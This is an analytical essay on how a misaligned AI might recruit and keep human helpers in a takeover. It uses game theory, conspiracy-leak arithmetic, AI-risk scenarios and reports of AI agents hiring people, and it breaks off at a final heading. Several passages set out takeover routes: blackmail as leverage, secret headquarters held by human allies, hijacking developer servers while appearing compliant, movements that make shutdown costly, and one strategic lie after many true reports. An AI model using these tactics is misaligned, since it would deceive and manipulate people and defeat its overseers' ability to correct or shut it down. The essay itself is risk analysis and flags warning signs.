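# One-time extraction and sustained cooperation: are scams, spy handling or cults the better model for how an AI would keep human allies?

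## The objection to using scams as a model

People who write about AI risk often use scams as a model of how an AI might manipulate humans. A common objection is that an AI that relied on human helpers would have to keep them helping, as intelligence services do with spies and cults do with members. An intelligence officer needs the same spy to supply documents month after month, whereas a scammer can disappear once the victim has transferred the money. We may therefore learn little from scammers' methods about how an AI would sustain cooperation.

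In espionage, the officer who directs, pays and supports a spy is called a handler, and the spy is called an agent. Because "agent" is also the usual word for an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, "recruited agent" is a clearer name for the spy. A more neutral term for "cult" is "high-demand group", meaning a religious or other group that asks for much of its members' time, money and loyalty.

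The AI in question is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and that conflict with what people want. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes the outcome he fears from such systems, in which they take all power from humans and run the world for ends that no human chose. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, uses a related term, "potentially rogue AI", for an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Bengio defines his term by the potential harm rather than by the system's goals. A system can be misaligned and still do little damage because it lacks the ability or opportunity.

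An AI would need human helpers because software has no hands and cannot sign a lease. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit people to rent servers and property where the AIs would be hard to shut down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask for their help. They compare this to crime bosses who kept running their businesses from prison. That comparison is closer to spy handling than to scams, because an imprisoned boss depends on lieutenants who keep obeying.

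Other writers combine one-time extraction and sustained cooperation without noting the difference. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, part of a website that pairs takeover stories with the capabilities they would require, describes an AI that relies on "social engineering" and on long-horizon planning. Social engineering is the security term for tricking people into giving up access or information. A typical case takes one phone call, whereas a long-horizon plan may depend on the same person helping again a year later.

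### Three relationships, three kinds of helper

One-time extraction means getting a single valuable act from a person, usually a payment, after which the deceiver has no further use for the relationship. The length of the preparation doesn't matter, so a con artist who courts someone for three months to get one payment is still practicing one-time extraction.

Repeated extraction means taking value from the same person several times without giving a real return. For example, a scammer might charge a victim a fee to release a nonexistent lottery prize, then a tax on the prize, then a fine for paying the tax late.

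Sustained cooperation is a person's continued performance of useful acts over time, each of which they could refuse. The lottery victim could also have refused each payment, so the ability to refuse doesn't separate cooperation from repeated extraction. One difference is that people who cooperate for years usually get something they value in return, whether money, praise, company or safety. Another is that extraction uses up what the victim has. Each payment shrinks a bank balance, but a clerk can copy files every week for ten years and still have the key to the filing room. Some relationships involve both, as when a member of a high-demand group hands over a salary and also recruits newcomers at weekends.

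The people involved also differ, mainly in what they know. A deceived victim acts on a false belief about what they will get from the act, and loses by it. An unwitting helper does not know whom or what they are helping, but may lose nothing. For example, a technician paid the market rate to install servers for a shell company gets a fair deal, even though the client's identity is false. A knowing ally understands that they are helping an AI, knows at least roughly what its aims are, and helps anyway. "Human ally" covers anyone who keeps helping an AI pursue its aims, so it includes knowing allies and those unwitting helpers who keep helping. Karnofsky draws a similar distinction in passing when he imagines AIs working with "unwitting, or allied" humans to build robots with hidden back doors.

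The distinction affects how the help ends. A victim stops helping when they discover the loss, while the technician might stop on learning who the client is, or might not care. A knowing ally has much less to find out, so their help lasts until their fears, hopes or circumstances change. The distinction also affects recruitment. Karnofsky's list of methods includes deception, threats and sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. Such promises can only persuade someone who has heard that the AIs expect to be in charge.

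### The four premises

Set out in full, the objection has four premises.

1. Frauds extract once and disengage.
2. An AI seeking power would need people to keep helping it.
3. The methods that win a single payment differ from the methods that keep cooperation going.
4. Espionage and high-demand groups rely on long relationships, so they model the AI case better than fraud does.

The premises are not equally important. The rest depend on premise 2, because if nobody has to come back, the scammer's habit of leaving doesn't make scams a poor model. Premise 4 is the only one that could be false without defeating the whole objection, because scams might be a poor model even if spy handling and cults were too.

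Premise 1 is a generalization about fraud, so one persistent swindler would not refute it, but evidence that fraudsters routinely return to the same people would. How common repeat extraction looks depends on whether we count victims or revenue. If nine victims in ten pay once and the tenth pays twenty times, in equal amounts, then most victims are cases of one-time extraction, but about two thirds of the revenue comes from the person who kept paying. Romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds affection over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake investment, is an obvious place to look for repeat extraction. Evidence that fraudsters turn victims into workers would be worse for the premise, since the objection says that fraud teaches us nothing about keeping people useful.

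Premise 2 requires that an AI need the same humans repeatedly, not just that it need humans. An AI that could hire a new stranger for every errand would depend on many people but have no reason to keep any of them. Evidence that strangers hired this way could do the work would therefore count against the premise, even if AI systems stayed wholly dependent on human labor. A plan that required very few acts would also count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it possible that a superintelligent AI would need at most about two helpers who can get into a biology laboratory.

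Premise 2 also weakens as machines take over the work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper on whether humans and AI could go on benefiting each other, recommends monitoring how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems need still requires humans. The paper is concerned with human bargaining power, but the measure also applies to loyalty. As it falls, there are fewer tasks for which an AI would have to keep anyone loyal, so Premise 2 could stop being true from one decade to the next.

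Premise 3 would be weaker if the flattery, secrecy and small first requests that precede a fraudulent payment also predicted who was still cooperating a year later. The distinction between getting someone to act once and keeping their help would then lose most of its importance. Blackmail is a test case, because a trick that gets someone to commit one compromising act may also provide the threat that forces them to keep cooperating.

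The nearest thing to premise 3 in recent writing on AI is *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026. It rejects the picture of the AI as a salesman with a pitch. In its main example, a busy politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician learns to listen. Later, among many true and useful reports, the AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. This kind of trust comes from service, which a scammer who plans to leave quickly has no time to provide. The example only partly fits the objection. The relationship is long and the politician gets real value from it, but the harm comes from a single false claim that the politician believes. The essay also says that an AI would only have to succeed occasionally, on particular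 decisions.

The comparison in premise 4 can fail in two ways. First, spies and cult members might not stay as long as the objection assumes. This can be checked against the retention rate, the share of recruits still cooperating after a given time. If that rate is low, spy handling and cults are as much examples of losing helpers as of keeping them. Second, the relationships might last for reasons that an AI could not reproduce.

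A third precedent might also fit better than either. A reader who commented on the essay about persuasive AIs proposed the technical adviser. The reader noted that such advisers often have slanted aims, such as playing up the threats in their own field, and that they have real influence without being irresistible, yet democracies have survived them. The author replied that an AI would be more like an adviser and an executive assistant combined, able to summarize the documents and conversations that the decision-maker would otherwise have read or heard first-hand.

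### What a precedent can establish

The objection swaps one analogy for another, so its strength depends on how well analogies can support a conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy starts from a source that resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, and concludes that the target has that feature or a similar one. Here the source might be a handler with a recruited agent, and the target an AI with a human helper. In both cases one party needs further acts from another who can refuse, and the further feature is whatever handlers do to secure those acts. The argument does not prove its conclusion, which gains some support from the known similarities and loses some because of the known differences.

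A human case can still be a model for an AI, even though an AI is not a person. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. For the comparison to hold here, one side must depend on the other's continued willingness to cooperate in both cases.

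Adding more resemblances doesn't help much either. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they circle the sun as the Earth does, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. These resemblances are real but nearly worthless as evidence of life. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set two stricter conditions. The shared features must be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer, and nobody must have shown that the target lacks the essential properties and causes found in the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal condition as on the right track but too strict as a general rule, since it would exclude analogies in mathematics and those that rest on a strong statistical correlation.

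Hesse's conditions apply to the inference marked by "so" in premise 4. The long relationships in espionage are only a resemblance of Reid's kind until someone explains why they last. If a recruited agent stays because a state can promise a new home and a pension, then an AI with no state behind it lacks that cause, and the years of service recorded in the files don't show that it could keep human allies.

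Within those limits, a historical precedent can suggest mechanisms. The encyclopedia gives the example of a pharmacologist named Schaumann, who noticed in 1934 that a compound chemically similar to morphine made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed that the compound might also kill pain, and trials on animals and then on humans confirmed it. The curled tails were a reason to run the trials, but the trials were still needed to show that the compound killed pain. Similarly, if a technique recurs in fraud, espionage and high-demand groups, that would be a reason to look for it in AI systems, and a better reason than if it appeared in only one of the three.

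Precedents can also supply base rates, such as how many recruits drop out in the first year, but these need more caution. Uncaught spies are missing from the public record, and rates for human recruiters may not hold for an AI. The most practical use of precedents is probably to identify warning signs. If manipulated people tend to hide a relationship from colleagues or accept odd errands without asking their purpose, an employer can watch for that behavior without knowing whether the manipulator is a human or an AI.

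None of this can prove that an AI would behave like a handler or a swindler. The philosopher John Norton, whom the encyclopedia discusses, holds that the warrant for an inference by analogy comes from facts about the target, which here is AI. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* separates three functions of analogy: teaching through a vivid image, suggesting that something may exist, and supporting the belief that it does. The scam story teaches well because nearly everyone has had a scam call. But writers can also choose a vivid image for its effect, such as the spy who served for decades to cause alarm, or the sect that fell apart over money to reassure. The protection against this is to collect failures as well as successes, and precedents that contradict the picture as well as those that fit it.

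Even when nobody mistakes a model for proof, it affects what people look for. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the lines of light that atoms emit for the patterns of a vibrating fork, until quantum theory showed that the lines had a different explanation. Similarly, a bank that thinks of AI manipulation as a scam will look for sudden, large, uncharacteristic transfers. It would miss a helper who is paid to rent the same server every month.

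## Why keeping help is a different problem from getting it once

Premise 3 is that getting a payment and sustaining cooperation take different methods. Game theory offers a first test of this premise because it analyzes people who will meet only once separately from people who expect to meet again.

### One meeting and many

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose a clerk agrees to copy documents for a stranger who promises to pay. The clerk can copy the real files or hand over worthless ones, and the stranger can send real money or forged notes. The clerk's payoff comes first in each cell:

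| | Stranger pays | Stranger cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk copies the real files | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Clerk hands over fakes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

R, the reward, is what each player gets if both keep the bargain (3). T, the temptation, goes to a player who cheats an honest partner (5), and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to that partner (0). P, the punishment, is what each gets if both cheat (1). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, cheating is the better move whatever the other player does. If the stranger pays, the clerk gets 5 for fakes and 3 for real files. If the stranger cheats, the clerk gets 1 for fakes and nothing for real files. The stranger's position is the same, so both cheat and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

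A con artist gets around this by misrepresenting the game. The victim delivers because they think payment will follow automatically, which would make honesty the profitable choice. They only have to believe this until the handover.

If the two expect to deal again, each can base their next move on what the other does now. The simplest such strategy, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) showed that the threat of returning to mutual defection can sustain cooperation between players who care enough about the future.

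How much is enough depends on δ (delta), the probability that another round will follow this one. The same symbol can stand for how much a player values a payoff next round compared with the same payoff now, and the mathematics hardly changes. Against a grim-trigger player, someone who always cooperates earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Someone who defects at once earns T in this round and P in every later one, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

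R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player who cheats gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, there is one later round on average, so the gain equals the expected loss.

A larger gain from cheating raises the threshold for δ. If the stranger could get 20 by cheating, say by emptying the clerk's savings account, δ would have to be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. Fraudsters who can take everything in one transfer therefore have little reason to stay honest for later rounds. A handler who wants documents next month as well as this month has more to lose by cheating.

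S does not appear in the condition because a player facing grim trigger knows the other side will start by cooperating. A real helper doesn't know that. Suppose the clerk thinks the stranger is equally likely to play grim trigger or to cheat from the start. The threshold for trusting the stranger is then 1 − (R − P)/(T − S), which is 0.6 with the payoffs above. If betrayal would mean prison, so that S is −5, the threshold rises to 0.8. The more a helper stands to lose from betrayal, the longer they must expect the relationship to last before they will risk the first act.

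People follow this theory only loosely. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play against a computer and told them it used grim trigger. The payoffs again made 0.5 the threshold. Among university students, the share who cooperated in the first round rose from 10 percent when δ was 0.1 to 76 percent when it was 0.7. But across the three groups of subjects, only 1 to 3 percent followed the theory exactly, and in each group at least 40 percent went back to cooperating at some point after their own defection had made it pointless.

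In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when the condition isn't met and theory rules cooperation out, cooperation falls to low levels as players gain experience. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is still a stable outcome. Two players with good reason to trust each other may therefore never start cooperating.

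The model also assumes that each player sees what the other did in the last round. A clerk who expects money every month will notice the first month without it. Someone promised a reward only at the end, such as a place in heaven or a share of power after a takeover, cannot find out whether the promise was kept until it is too late to respond. A deceiver can therefore use deferred rewards to keep someone working for a long time with the same kind of false belief that a con artist uses in a one-time scam.

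### When one side knows the last round

In the model, players cooperate only if there is always a chance of another round. If both know they will meet exactly ten times, both cheat in the tenth round because nobody can punish them afterward. In the ninth, each knows the other will cheat in the tenth anyway, so they have no reason to cooperate and cheat then too. By the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, they cheat in every earlier round as well.

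A deceiver who plans to leave knows which round will be the last, but the helper does not. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) analyzes a related case in which two partners each privately know when they will have to leave, and the partnership ends when the first one goes. If the two dates are unrelated, cooperation can last until the final round, when the partner who is leaving shirks and the other works. The partner who is leaving still works in the second-to-last round, because the other probably expects to continue and will keep working only if nothing seems wrong.

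If a player who works loses 1 and the other gains 3, this arrangement requires at least a one-in-three chance that neither leaves before the next round. The threshold would be the same if neither partner knew any dates, so secretly knowing the end does not make cooperation harder. If both dates were public, the partners would not cooperate at all. When they probably share the same date, simple threats no longer sustain cooperation, but Salmi shows that the partners can still cooperate for a long time by randomizing their choices as the end approaches.

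A swindler who plans to disappear in March has good reason to hide the date and behave impeccably until then. During that time, a loyal partner and a treacherous one act alike, so a clean record is weak evidence of what someone will do when the stakes are highest. An AI that gives a politician many true reports before one false one fits this pattern.

This makes premise 3 less plausible as a general claim about fraud, though it holds best for quick scams. A romance-baiting scammer who spends three months on a victim has to keep that person coming back, as a handler does, and similar methods should work for both during that time. But the scammer doesn't need a way to keep the relationship going after the first large betrayal.

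Players in experiments also learn to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found this pattern when they reanalyzed five earlier experiments in which players knew which round was the last, and ran a new one. With practice players began defecting earlier, but so slowly that in simulations of games with payoffs favorable to cooperation, some cooperation remained even after long experience. A helper who suspects that the relationship has an end date may thus keep helping for quite a while.

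### Agreements that no court enforces

A recruited agent whose handler withholds the money cannot sue. Economists have studied agreements that courts won't enforce mainly between firms and between employers and workers. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, call them relational contracts, meaning informal agreements that people keep because they value the future relationship. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gave the basic rule that a party stops cooperating if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of the gains expected from continuing.

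Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, reviews this literature and sets out a condition that takes imperfect checking into account. In simplified notation, a helper and an employer can sustain an agreement only if

δG ≥ c/ρ.

Here c is how much worse off the helper is for doing this period's work properly, and ρ (rho) is the probability that the employer checks it. G is how much more the two would have together, from the next period onward, if they continued than if they parted. If c is 2 and the employer always checks, the future gain must be worth at least 2 today. If the employer checks half the time, it must be worth at least 4. A handler who can rarely tell whether a report is true therefore needs a more valuable relationship than one who can inspect what the helper delivers.

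How the two divide G does not matter in this model, because an employer who values the future can pass some of that value on as a bonus. But the employer will pay a promised bonus only if the future relationship is worth more than the money saved by withholding it. In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) shows that this need for self-enforcement limits the pay an employer can promise.

The helper must also expect to do better by staying than by leaving, or the threat of dismissal has no force. The technician who installs servers for a shell company at the market rate could earn the same elsewhere, and so would be no worse off without this client. To get careful work month after month, the company would have to pay more than the market rate, offer a bonus that the technician believes it will pay, or rely on the courts, which are available for ordinary work. Watson (2021) notes in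 *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement. The theory applies most directly to helpers whose work is secret or illegal, since neither side could take such an agreement to court.

Good alternatives make promises harder to believe. According to Baker and colleagues, a firm may be unable to improve on even a mediocre market arrangement, because both sides know they can fall back on that market after breaking a promise. Similarly, an employer who can quickly replace a helper has little to lose by cheating them.

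An employer may also hide how well it could do without a worker. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) models an employer whose outside options are private. If the employer has the bargaining power, it wants to understate those options so that the worker trusts its promise to pay, and then it wants to break that promise. A handler who tells a recruited agent "we can't manage without you" may be doing the same.

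Knowing how others were treated gives helpers some protection. Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, found that a firm's reputation among its own workers can support unwritten agreements. Helpers kept apart for secrecy cannot tell each other how they were treated, so the scheme also gives up the trust that a good reputation would bring.

### What leaving costs

A helper may stay because staying is attractive, but also because of what they would lose by leaving. This exit cost can include friends, income, self-respect or safety from prosecution, and in a high-demand group it may include nearly everyone the person knows.

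Let v be the net value to the helper of each further period of help, o the value of a period spent on the best alternative, and X the exit cost, which the helper pays once on leaving. Staying for good is worth v/(1 − δ), and leaving now is worth o/(1 − δ) − X. The helper stays if

X ≥ (o − v)/(1 − δ).

Suppose the work brings the helper 2 per period and the alternative is worth 0, so the helper would stay even if leaving carried no penalty. Then the payments stop while the effort and worry continue, and v falls to −1. With δ = 0.9, staying is now worth −10 in total. A helper who can leave freely does so at once, but one who would lose 12 by leaving stays.

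The helper in this example can keep delaying without being confused, because each month of delay brings a loss of 1 and postpones a loss of 12, which may never come if the relationship ends by itself. An outsider who saw only the years of service might mistake them for loyalty.

Penalties for leaving keep a person in place more reliably than they produce good work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players may sit out a round for a payoff between those for mutual cheating and mutual cooperation. A player who expects to be cheated does better to sit out. If a penalty for leaving pushes that payoff below the one for mutual cheating, the player does better to stay in, but the best response to a cheat is still to cheat. Similarly, a clerk who can't safely stop spying may turn up every month with worthless files. To get real ones, the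 handler has to check them and make a bonus or the threat of exposure depend on the result.

In blackmail, the evidence of a single crime can serve as an exit cost for years, which blurs the line that premise 3 draws.

### The arithmetic of retention and exposure

A recruiter who succeeds nine times in ten at the first request may still be very bad at keeping people, because small rates of refusal add up quickly. Suppose a helper agrees to each task with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. The chance of completing ten in a row is 0.9^10, or 0.35. A clerk asked for files every month for four years would have less than a 1 percent chance of agreeing to all 48 requests. Raising the agreement rate to 0.99 per request would increase that chance to 62 percent.

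Recruiting more people helps if the plan needs only one of them to finish. With ten such helpers, the probability that at least one completes all ten tasks is 0.99. But a plan that needs all ten to finish requires a hundred agreements without a refusal, and the chance of that is about 3 in 100,000.

Each additional helper is also another person who might talk. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per period of reporting the scheme, even after they stop helping. Ten helpers over ten periods have a hundred opportunities to report, so the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.37. The last column below gives the chance of both results, assuming that quitting and reporting are unrelated.

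| Helpers | At least one completes ten tasks | Nobody reports | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 20 | more than 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With these invented rates four is the best number of helpers, and the scheme still fails almost half the time.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to argue that large scientific conspiracies would soon leak. Grimes estimated each person's yearly chance of leaking from three cases: the US surveillance program PRISM, the Tuskegee syphilis study and a scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to about 250 in a million. At the lowest rate, up to 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5 percent chance of a leak. At the highest rate, the same formula gives a limit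 of about 21 people.

The true rate could lie outside that range. Grimes counted whole workforces as conspirators, which makes each person look more discreet than they were. But all three secrets came out, and the sample omits secrets that never did, which makes people look less discreet. Both rates are far below the 1 percent in the table, which is meant to illustrate the tradeoff, not to predict anyone's odds.

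All these calculations assume that one decision has no effect on the next. Grimes (2021), *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, states this assumption and calls the process memoryless. But people remember what they have already done. Someone who has done three favors may find the fourth routine, or may have broken a law along the way and feel unable to refuse. Suppose two helpers each have a 0.9 probability of agreeing to the first request. If each agreement halves the first helper's remaining chance of refusal, the probability of ten agreements in a row is 0.81. If the second helper grows suspicious, and the chance of agreement falls by two percentage points each time, that probability is 0.12.

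Success at the first request does not determine how many people will still be helping after the tenth, so a technique with an excellent record in fraud could be useless for retaining helpers. This is the best support the arithmetic gives premise 3.

Differences between people can look like growing loyalty. If half of the recruits always agree and the other half agree with probability 0.8, the average at the first request is still 0.9, but 55 percent complete ten tasks. The remaining recruits agree more often only because most of the reluctant ones have dropped out. A handler's long-serving agents may likewise have stayed because the handler chose them well rather than because the handler treated them well.

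Helpers' decisions may also be linked. If one news story would make all ten quit, having ten is little safer than having one. In the extreme case where they always act alike, the chance that at least one completes the tasks falls from 0.99 back to 0.35.

### Continued help and silence

A deceiver may need a person to keep helping, which takes effort each time, or only to stay silent, which takes no action. A scammer who has the money needs only silence, perhaps just for the few days it takes to move the funds. The sociologist Erving Goffman described how con artists calm their victims after the theft, which is a way of getting silence from people who will never help again.

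If a helper refuses a task, an employer can give it to someone else, but a single helper who reports the scheme may end it. Rewards that depend on continued work stop when a helper leaves, so they give that person no reason to keep quiet afterwards. Fear of prosecution can keep both current and former helpers quiet until they are offered immunity.

Unwitting helpers pose less risk of a leak. Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of the deception as possible leakers, and the technician who thinks the client is an ordinary company has no secret to reveal. That technician can still report something odd, such as a client who never appears on camera.

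Grimes also distinguishes conspiracies that need constant upkeep from single events that people only have to keep quiet about. When a conspiracy needs upkeep, the number of people involved stays about the same and the risk of exposure keeps growing. After a single event, no newcomers need to learn the secret, and those who know it gradually die. In the 2016 version of the model, the cumulative chance of exposure eventually falls as those people die, which cannot be right because a death does not undo an earlier leak. The 2021 version adds up the risk over time, so the chance of exposure can level off but never decline.

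Losing helpers makes a scheme harder to keep secret, because former helpers still know what they did. Suppose a scheme needs ten informed helpers at a time and replaces one each period. By the tenth period, nineteen people know about it. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any period, the chance that nobody has reported it by the end of the tenth is 0.23, compared with 0.37 if the original ten had stayed. Keeping the same people is therefore valuable even when replacements are easy to find.

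## Whether an AI would need people to keep helping it

Losing helpers is a problem only for an AI that needs them for long. Premise 2, that an AI seeking power would need people to keep helping it, combines four conditions: some steps of the AI's plan need people, those steps recur or depend on access that only one person has, no substitute can do the work, and the plan fails unless the people stay willing.

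All four conditions must hold for the same task, but one such task is enough for the AI to need continued help. If a plan requires a hundred errands by strangers and a weekly signature from one official, the AI still needs that official to keep signing.

### Work that software can't do

A shop in San Francisco shows on a small scale why an AI might need people. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by having them run real businesses, gave an AI manager called Luna a $100,000 budget and instructions to run the shop at a profit. Moneywise reports that people at the company had to sign the lease, and that they approve large purchases. The founders told Good Morning America that once the stock had arrived, Luna concluded that someone had to be there to open the shop every day. It then advertised for staff on the job site Indeed.

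Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AIs would want human allies for security as well as physical work. If people realized that AIs were planning a takeover, they could shut down the few places where most of the servers run. The AIs would therefore want an "AI headquarters", a property where they could operate safely. Human allies could acquire it, and the AIs could give them valuable inventions or instructions for making money. Since the site would officially belong to a person, the authorities might find it hard to detect or deal with.

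Karnofsky also describes a route that needs no human allies. AIs that found security holes in their developer's servers could use the machines for their own ends while appearing to do their assigned work. They would still depend on the company's technicians for power and repairs, but wouldn't have to win them over. This arrangement is fragile, because the company can switch the machines off as soon as it finds out.

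### One act or many

An AI with a secret headquarters would depend on the building's owner for as long as it used the site. The owner would have to deal with rent, repairs and inspectors' questions, and could sell the building or call the police at any point.

But a role can continue when the people in it change. If a company holds the lease, its managers can come and go. The plan may also be short, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that an AI might need only a couple of helpers with access to a biology laboratory. Such helpers would be hard to replace, but the AI might need one of them only once, for example to open a particular freezer.

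### Supporters, patrons and people who rely on the AI

Some writers imagine helpers who do much less than run a headquarters. The "memetic cocoon" scenario (memetic refers to ideas that spread from person to person) starts with an AI that can shape beliefs on a large scale but can't seize factories or data centers without a serious risk that people would shut it down. It runs in only a few places, so its opponents know where to find it. The AI therefore builds a religious, political or social movement until shutting the AI down would harm or outrage too many people. After that, it has its followers build the machines that would let it do without them.

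Some followers join because they revere the AI, while others treat the reverence as a metaphor for a profitable partnership. The most cynical join because they expect the AI to win and want to be on its side.

A movement like this can protect the AI just as well even if a fifth of its members leave each year, as long as the same number join. Most members would only have to object to a shutdown, as users of a retired OpenAI model have already done, and that takes far less effort than stealing documents. The scenario requires a long period in which an AI can sway millions of people but can't yet replace them. It also requires that very few such AIs exist, since otherwise one of them would probably find a quicker route to power. Its author concedes both points and thinks AI is currently far from that concentrated.

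*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on how little persuasive skill a takeover would require, proposes that an AI could recruit ambitious individuals. It could back many of them at once and put more effort into those who make progress, until one of them runs a country. The head of an AI company would be an even more convenient target, because the company's models write code that runs almost everywhere. According to the essay, twentieth-century dictators had enough power to order the construction of whatever an AI would need before it could do without people.

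The essay answers several objections. One is that power is subject to something like an efficient market, in which rivals have already taken the easy routes and society resists anyone who finds a new one. The essay replies that revolutions are common anyway. Another objection is that dictators were lucky. The essay replies that an AI could wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did, and that backing many people reduces the role of luck.

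These replies make it plausible that an AI could help someone into power, but they don't show that the person would keep obeying it. A minor candidate may badly need the AI's advice, but one who becomes head of state, with an army and a police force, has other sources of help and loses less by breaking the bargain. Many dictators ruled for life, which is evidence that rulers can last, but not that their backers kept control of them. The AI would be in a stronger position if the ruler's surveillance system also ran on it, because dropping the AI would then be dangerous. The candidates who failed would also be a problem, since they would know the AI had helped them and have little reason to protect it.

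People might also keep dealing with an AI simply because it is useful. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that politicians will trust AI advice because doing so usually benefits them. Those who check everything would work more slowly and lose out to those who don't. Premise 2 would then be true, but the AI could easily meet the need it describes, without any special technique to keep a politician coming back.

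However, someone can rely on an AI without being willing to do whatever it wants. A politician who takes its advice on budgets may still refuse a strange request, and can switch to another AI. The essay's author recommends using AIs with conflicting goals to catch each other's lies, but doubts that this would be enough. The AIs might collude instead, or might never see the lie. Even a politician who saw evidence of a lie might dismiss it as an ordinary mistake.

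### Strangers hired for single tasks

AI agents can already use RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, to look for strangers to run errands. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks*, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks. Software had posted about a third of them, and the median price was $25 per worker. All but three listings, including every one posted by software, labeled the poster as human, so applicants could not reliably tell who was hiring them.

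Krook argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) that an AI could assemble a team for a crime by hiring people who might not know they were taking part in one. They could drive, carry things and meet other people, so the AI could act in the physical world before anyone had built advanced robots. Helpers who don't know about the crime may also lack criminal intent, so fear of prosecution is less likely to deter them.

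Most jobs on RentAHuman seem to be one-time. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) studied 779 task listings from late May, nearly all from that site. Almost half required physical action, but only 19 percent asked for work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. The share was 39 percent among the 72 listings whose labels named an agent or bot as the requester, but that difference came almost entirely from listings under one name. Without those listings, the share was 3 in 36, lower than among listings labeled as human. The labels also don't prove that an AI was acting independently.

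Strangers who will never deal with each other again face a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so requesters on the site protect themselves by demanding proof. YeckehZaare found that 37 percent of listings asked for photographs and 31 percent for evidence of identity. Workers have less protection. Either Mehta or Deshkumar applied for a small social media task and completed it, but the requester neither accepted the application nor paid. Requesters had filled only a small fraction of the places they advertised, so the site is better evidence that software can find applicants than that it can get work done.

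For simple errands, an AI could hire strangers instead of relying on lasting cooperation, much as intelligence services already recruit saboteurs online for single jobs. This works less well when a task requires secrecy or access to a restricted site, because each new stranger is another possible witness and few of them can enter a data center. The AI also needs money and an account on the hiring site. Krook notes that an AI agent gets these from its user, so it may still depend on one person even if it never hires the same worker twice.

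### Employees who don't know what their work serves

People in ordinary jobs can work for years without being loyal to their employer's aims. Luna, an AI manager, hired two full-time workers for the San Francisco shop. Fortune (2026) reports that their formal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. At a café the company also runs, an AI agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The shop workers know they have an AI manager, but they could do the same job without knowing where the profits go.

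An AI employer needs someone in each job, but it doesn't have to be a particular person. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), a magazine report from August, describes a San Francisco store managed by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An AI that can dismiss staff and pay others to replace them has solved much of the problem of keeping human help.

An AI that hires employees depends on the lasting cooperation of whoever owns the business. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease and could close the shop at any time. An AI with hidden aims would need an owner who didn't know about them or didn't object. Workers may have doubts too. One of Luna's two recruits told reporters he had been wary of the job because of AI scams.

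### Other AIs and machines

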